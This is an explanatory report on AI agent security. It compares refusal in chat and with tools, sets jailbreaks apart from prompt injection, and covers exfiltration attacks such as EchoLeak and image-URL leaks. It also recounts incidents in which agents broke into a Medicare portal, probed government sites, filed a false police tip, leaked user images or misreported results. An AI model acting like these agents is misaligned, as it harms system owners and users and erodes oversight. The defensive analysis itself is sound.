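*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure. It took harmful requests that a model had already refused in chat and counted how often the matching request with tools led to an unsafe call. Its 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law. Across five open-weight models, the rate ranged from 9.8% for Command R 7B to 51.9% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low rate makes it look safer than it was, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt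 helped some models much more than others, bringing Gemma 3 27B down from 25% to 3% but Qwen3-14B only from 63% to 39%.

A model can also refuse a request in words and still act on it in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira looked for this in 17,420 runs with six leading models of early 2026. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79.3%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7.2%. Even with a safety reminder, the six models together both refused and made a forbidden call in 219 runs.

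These numbers look worse than they are. Only a refusal in the model's last message counts, and that message comes after all its tool calls, so in some of these runs the model may have opened the records and then declined to hand them over. That is still a violation if the model wasn't supposed to open them, but it is better than a leak. Claude's good results also come largely from its tendency not to use tools. With neutral instructions, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24% of runs.

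Most of these models are small or have since been replaced. For newer ones, the best public evidence comes from developers' own reports, but the developers don't test the same requests in both settings. Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 without its extra filters. The model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests sent as single messages with no system prompt. As a programming agent, it refused 90.3% of the time on 61 malicious prompts, each run ten times. It also refused 85.71% of 112 malicious computer-use tasks. Because the requests differ, the lower agent figures aren't proof that the model is less likely to refuse when acting as an agent.

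On the same tests, Claude Opus 5 did better in chat (96.34%) and when operating a computer (93.75%), but worse as a programming agent (83.6%). A good refusal score with one set of tools is therefore weak evidence about refusal with another. Newer models don't reliably do better either. Claude Opus 5.5 was released three weeks after Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of the models compared and refused malicious requests at the lowest.

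### One weakness behind both failures

These experiments also suggest an objection to treating harmful actions and harmful advice separately. If a model refuses a request in chat but complies when it has tools, both kinds of failure may come from one weakness in how it turns recognition of harm into refusal. The developer could fix that weakness once, and dividing the work between two teams might only delay the fix.

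Rodríguez and colleagues found that a pattern of internal activity that marks harmful requests in chat also marks them when the model has tools, and vice versa. With tools, the models still detected the harm but needed a much stronger signal before they refused. Gupta and colleagues restored the internal refusal signal to its chat level in the middle of agent runs, which reversed between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. Mostly, the model stopped using the tool rather than finding a safer way to use it.

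Training has had mixed results. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which training on written refusals carried over to tool calls in three combinations of model and training recipe, without disrupting the harmless behaviour tested. In other cases, the same approach left Qwen2.5-7B repeating fragments of tool calls, and made Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stop using tools even for harmless requests.

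Harmful advice and harmful agent actions probably have overlapping causes, which is a good reason for the developer to work on them together. But each needs its own test, because a score in one setting predicts so little about the other. The developer can usually correct bad advice for all its users at once by retraining the model or tightening a filter. It can't fix every problem an agent causes, because the company that deploys the agent decides which databases it can open, and only that company can cancel a leaked password or tell its customers what happened.

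Some agent failures also happen without a harmful request to refuse. An agent that copies too many people on an email while doing a legitimate job would pass any refusal test, in chat or with tools. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents for data leakage, and *SG KR AISI Agent Evaluation Data Leakage 2026* (2026) calls leakage in ordinary operation "a first-order agent-safety concern distinct from adversarial exfiltration". The institutes also found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did.

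### Malware, a home address and a payment

Writing malware is a harmful output, and running it on someone else's system is an attack. This distinction works well when one party writes the malware and another runs it. TechInformed's *AI agents need security tests based on actions not answers* reports that Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI for malware-related preparation. Such preparation can be serious, but a person still has to launch the attack.

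A programming agent can write a program and run it within a minute, and it may also be easier to misuse. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes tests in which putting a model inside a coding agent made jailbreaks 1.6 times as successful on average, and up to a third of the resulting malicious programs ran without changes. But execution alone doesn't make a case a security threat rather than harmful advice, because it also matters whose machine the program runs on and whether the owner agreed. A researcher who has an agent run malware on her own isolated machine has violated nobody's rights.

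The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* covers a test from early 2026 in which Anthropic's model, while operating a computer, typed detailed weapons instructions into a spreadsheet. Anthropic had found such misuse to be absent or much rarer in text-only chats. The model was acting as an agent, but filling in cells in the user's own spreadsheet harms nobody. The danger came from the instructions themselves, so by the same reasoning this was a harmful output delivered through a tool. A developer who tested only chat would miss it, and a customer couldn't have prevented it with tighter permissions.

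Suppose a man asks an assistant where his former partner lives, and it gives him her address. The assistant has only produced text, and he would still have to go there to hurt her. But she loses some privacy as soon as he reads the answer, and she may have a legal right over that information.

The category depends on where the address came from. If the model learned it from a public web page, this is a harmful output, and the remedy is a safeguard against locating private individuals. If a shop's assistant looked it up in the customer database and gave it to someone with no right to it, this is data theft, even though it took the form of a sentence. The shop should have limited the assistant to the logged-in customer's records. The two answers could be identical, so a grader who reads only the conversation can't tell them apart.

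Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often models made a forbidden tool call and then included personal data in the reply, which is close to the database version. Given hostile requests and neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 11% of runs and the other five models in 42% to 57%. A safety reminder cut the rate to 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to between 19% and 33% for the others.

The payment is the hardest of the three cases. An agent that handles a company's invoices drafts a $40,000 transfer to a fraudster's account and puts it in the finance manager's queue. No money moves until she approves it, so the draft seems at first to be a kind of advice.

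If the manager asked for the draft in order to cheat her employer, that is roughly right, because she knows what the draft is for and the agent has helped her commit fraud. But if an outsider planted false bank details in an invoice, the manager is a target, and she would unknowingly complete the attack by clicking. This is an attempted theft through a hijacked agent, and it can already count as an incident under NIST's definition, which includes imminent threats to violate security policy. The manager has to act before the harm occurs in both cases, but she intends the harm only in the first.

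Approval is an access control, and the agent must not be able to supply it. Gupta and colleagues include a wire-transfer tool in their finance tests, and one of their benchmark's checks marks a call as unsafe if a required approval field is empty or contains a claim that approval isn't necessary. A real approval can also fail if the manager sees only the agent's summary. In some of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, GPT-5.2 blacked out sensitive details in its written reply but included them in full in the tool call. The approval screen should therefore show her the transfer itself, with the account number and the source of the bank details.

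## What it means to bypass a guardrail

Bypassing a guardrail can mean that an agent fills in its own approval field, that a user talks a chatbot into writing malware, or that a stranger's email gets an agent to forward someone's tax returns. People in AI security often use the same words for all three events, even though the culprits, victims and evidence differ.

In a 2024 blog post, Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that can make guardrails fail, and counts prompt injection as one family of jailbreaks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, instead treats jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection in its list of top risks for language models, according to Resilient Cyber. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking.

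*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by what the adversary wants. A jailbreaker wants prohibited content, whereas someone who plants instructions in a web page or an email may want to steal data or trigger an unauthorised action. Those aims can overlap, since a user can also jailbreak an agent to steal data, so it is safer to distinguish the attacks by who the adversary is.

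### Adversary, victim and evidence

In a jailbreak, the adversary is the user. The victim is whoever the output later harms, though there may be no victim if the output is a rude joke that only the user reads. The evidence is a conversation in which the user makes a request that the developer's policy forbids and the model fulfils it. Microsoft advises companies to log the transcripts, the system prompt and the model's answers. Someone still has to check whether the answer is correct, because a confident but useless recipe for a poison shows that the safeguard failed, not that the user obtained dangerous information.

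In a prompt injection, the adversary is a third party and the victim is usually the user, whose side of the conversation can look normal. Proving that an injection succeeded therefore requires both the planted text and a matching action that the user didn't request. Planted text shows only an attempt if the agent didn't act on it, and a strange action may be the agent's own mistake if no planted text matches it.

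Microsoft warns that without good logs, an injection may leave "little or no obvious trace", according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*. David C suggests recording tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output. He thinks failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, and the early ones may show up as errors.

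The third event has no adversary. An agent gets around a limit while doing a legitimate task, and the victim is whoever set the limit or owns the system behind it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* covers a set of these cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026. In two of them, Claude models reached public data that the owner provides only for a fee. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of an online form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

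To prove a bypass, an investigator needs the record of what the agent did and the exact limit that applied. Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. This broke no stated rule, because its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms.

There may also be nobody looking for the evidence. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, more than two months after the model sent it on July 18. The company reviewed more than 141,000 runs to find the three break-ins from its hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

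### "Do not open this folder"

Suppose the user of the mailbox agent has a folder of client contracts and tells the agent, "Do not open this folder." Her instruction goes into the same prompt as the forty emails. The model will probably leave the folder alone most of the time, but one of the emails may contain an instruction to open it. A client may also ask about a contract, and the agent may treat answering him as more important than following her rule.

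She could instead give the agent a credential that doesn't cover the folder. The agent can still try to open it, but the mail server looks up the credential, finds no permission and returns an error. The server never reads the prompt, so nothing in the forty emails can change the result.

David C recommends that designers assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If only the instruction protects the contracts, the worst case includes losing them. The restricted credential prevents that loss unless the agent can find another way in, such as the colleague's password in an old message.

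An instruction can also describe a limit that doesn't exist. Anthropic's hacking tests used a prompt stating that the models had no internet access. According to Axios, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Content safeguards, such as filters and training models to follow instructions more reliably, do much worse against a determined attacker than against a fixed set of test attacks. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes an experiment by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by letting attackers keep adjusting their attempts. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the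 time against most of the 12. The defence that held up best stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 71% of the automated attacks that adapted. Another defence marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and attacks on it succeeded 28% of the time when fixed and 99% when adapted. In a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, people beat every defence.

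That experiment dates from October 2025, and developers have improved their safeguards since, but it is still a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate from a fixed test. The 12 defences relied on prompt wording, training, filter models or secret checks, and none removed any of an agent's permissions.

Meta's "Rule of Two", which Willison discusses in the same post, does work through permissions. It lists three abilities: processing untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Until someone can reliably detect injections, an agent should have at most two of them in one session unless a person supervises it. The mailbox agent has all three when it clears the backlog. The user could let it write drafts but not send them, which would protect her tax returns but require her to click "send" forty times.

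Willison likes the rule but pointed out that it permits an agent to read untrusted text and change things, which may do damage even if the agent has no private data to leak. Meta researcher Mick Ayzenberg replied that the rule treats any system that matters as sensitive, so an agent with only those two properties would have to work in isolation. Meta also changed the label on the two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

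Access controls fail too, usually because somebody set them up wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox (an isolated test environment) in its recent internal evaluations, but it does report that models used configuration mistakes, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. These failures are easier to fix than a model's judgement, because an engineer can find the wrong setting, correct it and test the fix. Anthropic says in The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* that alignment training alone may not prevent unintended actions, and that restricted access and continuous monitoring are also necessary.

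### How serious is a jailbreak?

Microsoft's 2024 post argues that a jailbreak is a technique, so the severity of an incident should depend on the consequences of the whole event, not on the jailbreak itself. Microsoft considers an incident harmful but limited if the model shows harmful content only to the user who asked for it, and more severe if the jailbreak makes the system take automated actions or show the content to other people.

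Microsoft (2023) had already announced a severity table for AI flaws along these lines. Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user clicking on anything. The rating is Important if the user has to click. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft classes the flaw as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. Poisoned training data is similarly rated Critical if the corrupted model makes decisions about other users, and Low if it affects only the attacker.

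To test the rule, suppose a customer of an online shop finds a sentence that makes the shop's model ignore its developer's instructions one time in twenty. If the model powers a chatbot, the customer can get it to write an insulting poem about the shop. He might post the poem online and embarrass the shop for a day.

The shop then connects the same model to its payment system so that it can issue refunds of up to $500. The customer uses the same sentence to claim refunds for things he never bought. In 200 attempts he can expect ten successes, which would cost the shop up to $5,000 (200 × 0.05 × $500). The shop changes the payment software so that it pays a refund only against a recorded order, and never more than the customer paid. The sentence still works on the model as often as before, but the customer no longer gets money for goods he didn't buy.

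The jailbreak was the same each time, so scoring the technique alone would have missed everything that mattered to the shop. A prompt injection could harm a customer instead. Willison quotes a warning from the browser company Brave that if someone's AI browser is signed in to their bank, asking it to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money.

The poem was a limited incident only because it was a poem. If the chatbot had produced working instructions for a biological weapon, the harm could have been serious even though only one user saw them. Microsoft lists actionable instructions for dangerous activity among the risks of a jailbreak, under "responsible AI" rather than "safety and security". Its principle of judging by consequences still works here if the consequences include what the reader may do next, but it is a mistake to treat content as limited just because only one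 user sees it.

The rule also applies only once there is an incident to rate. A developer who learns of a new jailbreak before anyone has misused it has to estimate what it could do, which is the purpose of the scoring framework now with the Frontier Model Forum. The two approaches are compatible if the developer uses the estimate to decide how quickly to fix the jailbreak and the shop rates its own incident by what it lost.

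### The Vassilev result

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that developers can't build filters that block every jailbreak, however much they improve them. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST, and IEEE Security & Privacy published his proof in May 2026. In NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, he says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

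The proof treats a prompt as a string of characters and considers only attacks that arrive through the prompt. A policy divides all possible prompts into those it blocks and those it allows. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. In the main version, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement:

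1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest one, somebody could add a few harmless words to it and get a longer prompt that the policy should also block.
2. Choose a large number *n* and take the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
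3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This search program is short. The number *n* takes up only about log₂ *n* bits and the rest has a fixed length. If *n* is 1,000,000, writing it takes 20 bits, so with 10,000 bits for the rest the program has 10,020.
5. If the search ever output a prompt, a program much shorter than *n* bits would have produced it, and the statement would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never finishes. The checker can't verify the statement for any blocked prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

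A second version of the argument covers real models, which can take in only a finite amount of text at once. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, but far too large for anyone to test them all.

The statement that the checker can't prove is about a prompt's complexity, not whether it is harmful. The proof alone doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that would output it. As written, the search in step 3 even relies on a program that can tell blocked prompts from allowed ones. A filter that refuses everything lets no attack through, so a correct version of the claim would also have to require the filter to let useful requests pass.

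The conclusion is probably right anyway for filters that people would want to use. Vassilev gives the example of a request to explain how people break bank encryption, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A filter can't always tell which, and the 12 broken defences are better evidence that such filters can be bypassed than the theorem is. His practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. He recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage from attacks that succeed, so that finding the next one takes more resources than attackers have.

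*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit that bears more directly on agents. If an AI writes programs and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run, no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones. For example, a program might try to solve a puzzle and perform a forbidden action only if it succeeds. That program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no procedure can establish this for every unsolvable puzzle. A gatekeeper that watches programs run, however, will eventually catch every violation of a ban.

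The difficulty comes mostly from programs designed to cause it. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all the known unsafe ones. But every time-saving gatekeeper failed against a program written to defeat it. Low failure rates in ordinary use are therefore poor evidence of safety against an attacker.

He also describes two defenses that still work. A monitor can intercept the forbidden action when a program attempts it, whatever the program was computing beforehand. Alternatively, the gatekeeper can admit only programs simple enough for it to check, though it will then reject some safe ones. In his smallest simulated systems, the crudest allowlist of this kind admitted 71.9% of the safe cases, and in slightly larger systems it admitted 47.3%.

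The mail server that controls access to the client folder works like the monitor. An attacker can phrase an injection in endless ways, but the agent can read a contract only if the server receives a request to open the folder. The server checks the credential against a finite list of permissions, which doesn't require interpreting anyone's intent. Vassilev's theorem concerns what a checker can prove about prompts. His definition of guardrails is broad enough to include access rules and approval steps, but the theorem doesn't prove that these fail, and it gives an attacker no way to open a folder with a credential that doesn't cover it. The attacker can still misuse the agent's permissions and may find a flaw in the server, but neither problem follows from Gödel's work.

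### Means and results

Lists of threats become confusing when they mix how an attack happened with what it led to. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI for this. The catalogue lists indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs separately, although according to the paper both describe the same attack with different objectives. Anyone who counts incidents by entry could count one attack twice.

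Bypassing a guardrail is a means, while theft, damage and harmful content are results. Almost any means can lead to almost any result, as these mostly invented cases illustrate:

| How it happened | Harmful output | Data theft | Compute hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user defeats a content safeguard | A chatbot explains how to make a poison | A customer talks a shop's agent into listing other people's orders | A customer has the shop's agent do his programming work at the shop's expense |
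| A stranger's text overrides the user's request | A summary of a web page comes out full of slurs | The mailbox agent forwards the tax returns | A programming agent runs a stranger's program on the user's cloud account |
| An agent gets round a limit by itself | An agent finds another way to publish a post that a site's moderators rejected for hate speech | An agent opens a file with a colleague's password and sends it to an outsider | An agent that has used up its budget switches to a colleague's cloud account |
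| Nobody bypasses a guardrail | An assistant gives a parent the wrong dose | A thief copies a mailbox with a stolen password | A thief runs models on a stolen key |

Guardrail bypass is therefore a means of attack, classified separately from the four threats, and an incident report should record it separately from the loss. The shop with the fraudulent refunds would record "jailbreak" as the means and "$5,000" as the result, then report the jailbreak to the model's developer and the loss to its own insurer.

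Rogue agent behaviour fills the whole third row of the table rather than a column because it concerns fault, not loss. An agent can also go rogue without bypassing a guardrail, as Haiku 4.5 did with the police form.

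## Data theft through and by AI agents

Another name for data theft is data exfiltration. The thief usually takes a copy, so nothing is missing afterwards and the owner may never notice. An AI agent can be involved in four ways, which differ in who intends the theft:

1. An outsider hijacks someone else's agent, usually with a prompt injection, and gets it to send him its user's data. The agent that forwarded the tax returns is an example.
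2. A criminal uses an agent as a tool for breaking into other people's systems and copying their files. The agent does what its user wants, and the victim may not use AI at all.
3. An agent leaks data by mistake during legitimate work, for instance by copying the wrong client on an email.
4. An agent takes data that nobody asked it to take, such as the contract it opened with a colleague's password.

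Accidental leaks and unrequested takings both happen without a human culprit. In a leak, the agent had permission to hold the data but sent it to the wrong place, while in a taking it never had that permission.

### The lethal trifecta

An outsider can steal data through a hijacked agent only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world, the three conditions listed in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The untrusted content carries the outsider's instructions, which the agent follows by sending him the private data.

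Removing any one of these three capabilities stops the theft, regardless of how well the model recognises injections. If the mailbox agent reads only messages from the user, no stranger can tell it what to steal. If it reads strangers' mail but can't open the tax returns, the thief can't get them even when his injection works. If it can read everything but send nothing, it may gather the tax returns as instructed, but they stay on the user's own screen.

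Meta's Rule of Two, which came out later in 2025, covers damage as well as theft.

The outgoing channel is probably the hardest of the three to remove, because almost any network request can carry data. When a chat window displays a picture, the user's browser requests the picture's web address from a server, and an attacker can get the model to write private data into that address. OpenAI warns in its guidance on link safety that an agent can leak data this way even if it writes nothing sensitive in the chat. An agent that can't send email may still be able to load an image, run a web search or invite an outsider to a meeting.

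### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail and files. Aim Security, an Israeli company, found it and disclosed it in June 2025, and the public catalogue of flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attack worked in four steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. She doesn't have to open it.
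2. Later she asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot searches for relevant material and picks up the attacker's email along with genuine company documents.
3. All of this enters one prompt. The hidden instructions tell the model to find the most sensitive information there and put it into the address of an image.
4. Copilot's answer includes the image. The employee's browser tries to load it, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

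In the EchoLeak attack, Aim's researchers got past both Microsoft's filter for catching injections and its rule about which sites could supply images. Microsoft then fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no customers who had lost data. EchoLeak shows only that such a theft was possible in a widely used product.

The employee didn't click on or approve anything. Copilot only looked up documents and wrote an answer, so NIST's request for information on agent security would probably have excluded it.

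PromptArmor, a company that sells security for AI products, reported a related flaw in the website where developers manage applications built on OpenAI's models. An attacker plants instructions in a data source that an application uses, and a customer triggers them by asking the application a question. The application flags the answer for review, and the data leaks only when a developer opens the conversation log, because the log page displays images. The attack therefore works even if the application itself never displays images.

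In January 2026 the same company demonstrated a data theft through Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer. Hidden text in a document got the agent to upload the user's files to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. Cowork's network rules blocked most outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work, so they didn't stop the upload to the attacker's account there.

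### How often injections succeed

A benchmark for prompt injection has to measure both how often an attack works and how much useful work the agent still does. *AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, has 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email and booking travel, and 629 test cases with planted instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 69% of the tasks without an attack. Under one strong attack, it did what the attacker wanted in about 48% of cases.

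Adding a detector that scanned tool results for injections cut the attack's success rate to about 8%. But the detector's frequent false alarms also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed to about 41%, too low for most people to keep using a mailbox agent.

Newer models resist single attacks much better. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers given one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in a test by Gray Swan. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance would grow to 38% after ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and to more than 99% after a hundred. The model therefore held out in some situations through all hundred attempts, but a thief who can write to the same mailbox every day still has a much better chance than 4.7%.

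Developers have since replaced both models, so neither set of rates describes the agents on sale in December 2026. Buyers comparing newer figures should check how many attempts the attacker had and how much work the agent completed with its defences on.

### Criminals who use agents

A criminal who runs his own agent can instruct it directly, so he doesn't need prompt injection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes one who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for weak points in their networks, collected passwords and helped decide which files to take. It also analysed stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal extorted victims by threatening to publish their data, not by locking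 them out of it, and some of his demands exceeded $500,000.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published that November, describes a group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

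Claude also slowed the operators down by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same intruders. Without those traces or the victims' names, outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's account.

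In a newer case, an unidentified hacker began using Claude to attack Mexican government agencies in December 2025. Gambit Security, an Israeli company that found the hacker's conversations with Claude, told Bloomberg in February 2026 that the hacker had taken about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claude at first warned that the requests looked malicious but later carried out many of them. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute said they had found no sign of a breach, so the extent of the theft is disputed. Conversation logs are weak evidence of how much was taken, since the espionage case showed that an agent can report a theft that didn't happen.

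Criminal use overlaps with harmful advice more than the other three cases do. The model's developer can train the model to refuse, filter the requests and close the account, much as it would for someone who asked for malware in a chat. The victim can do none of this and faces an ordinary break-in, though perhaps a faster one. The lethal trifecta doesn't apply because the victim may not have an agent to hijack.

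### Leaks that nobody intended

In *SG KR AISI Agent Evaluation Data Leakage 2026*, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support, software operations and web automation. The institutes used harmless requests and no attacks because earlier research on leakage had mostly looked at injections and jailbreaks. A filter for planted instructions can't prevent leaks that happen without an attack, since there are no planted instructions to detect.

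On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from users to image-hosting sites, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026). The links were unlisted, so nobody would find the images by browsing, but anyone with a link could open them. The hosting companies had already removed most of the images when OpenAI disclosed the leak, and OpenAI was working with them to remove the rest.

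The agents had the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on users' data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* reported that the company excludes business customers' data from training but uses consumers' data unless they opt out. Before training, OpenAI removes names, contact details and metadata, the hidden information stored with a file. This protects privacy less in pictures than in text, because a face or a letter on a desk can identify someone without metadata.

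Anonymisation also made it harder to deal with the leak. OpenAI said that its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images to the users who had supplied them, so it couldn't warn them. It declined to say when the agents had posted the images, or whether they were AI-generated or identified real people, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge how serious the leak was.

The images count as accidental leaks because OpenAI itself had given them to the agents. An agent may still have posted one deliberately, for example because another tool needed a web address for it. The mistake was putting a user's picture on an outside site, which OpenAI called "not an appropriate use of this data".

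### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) said it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI test, and nobody had asked it to break into anything.

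The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which researchers use to look up aggregate figures.

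When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a flaw that let it send instructions to the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or passwords, deleted data or kept a way back in.

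The stolen data was not very sensitive. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and that OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The access was more serious, because someone who can run commands on a server may be able to do much more than read file names. The test file was harmless, but creating it changed a government system without permission, so the agent affected the server's integrity as well as its confidentiality.

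It took about three months for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

| Date in eastern Australia (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
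| September 11 | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security office learn of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it from New York | 97 |

Some reports date the breach to June 18, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. But his government hadn't noticed the intrusion either, and might never have learned of it if OpenAI hadn't searched its own records.

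Australia set up a task force, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and promised its own Australian task force to prevent further attacks. Minister for Government Services Katy Gallagher asked for the data to be moved from the outdated portal to the government's newer, better protected one.

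### Attempts on other websites

Most of what is publicly known about the agents' other attempts comes from Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined tens of thousands of requests that agents had apparently sent through a free service for scanning web addresses. Agents had used the service to get round restrictions on their access since at least March 6. In May and June, they also tried to exploit flaws at three data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the open-data project Data USA, and AIHW. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and AIHW to OpenAI's agents. They found no sign that any of the exploits worked, but they could see only the requests that the service had made public.

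In all of these tasks, the agents were looking up ordinary facts and tried to break in only after normal requests had failed. Their methods became more aggressive between November 2025 and June 2026, which fits the idea that the agents learned them during training but doesn't prove it.

The AIHW case fits the definition of data theft poorly and is better classified as rogue behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), a firewall blocked the agents' attempts on June 20 and 21, so they fetched the file from a server that AIHW uses for testing. The agents bypassed the site's controls against automated visitors, but the file was already public and they took nothing confidential.

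It also makes an official statement by Marles look too generous. He said the agents' contact with AIHW and two state bodies had turned out to be "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. The agents may have accessed only public information, but trying to exploit a website isn't normal use.

Transluce's second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found the same pattern elsewhere. According to Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on June 17, including a crude attempt to trick its database. The attempt failed, and the department said its services were unaffected. The agents seem to have been working on a Google benchmark question about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reporting race-related harassment or bullying. More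 than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai".

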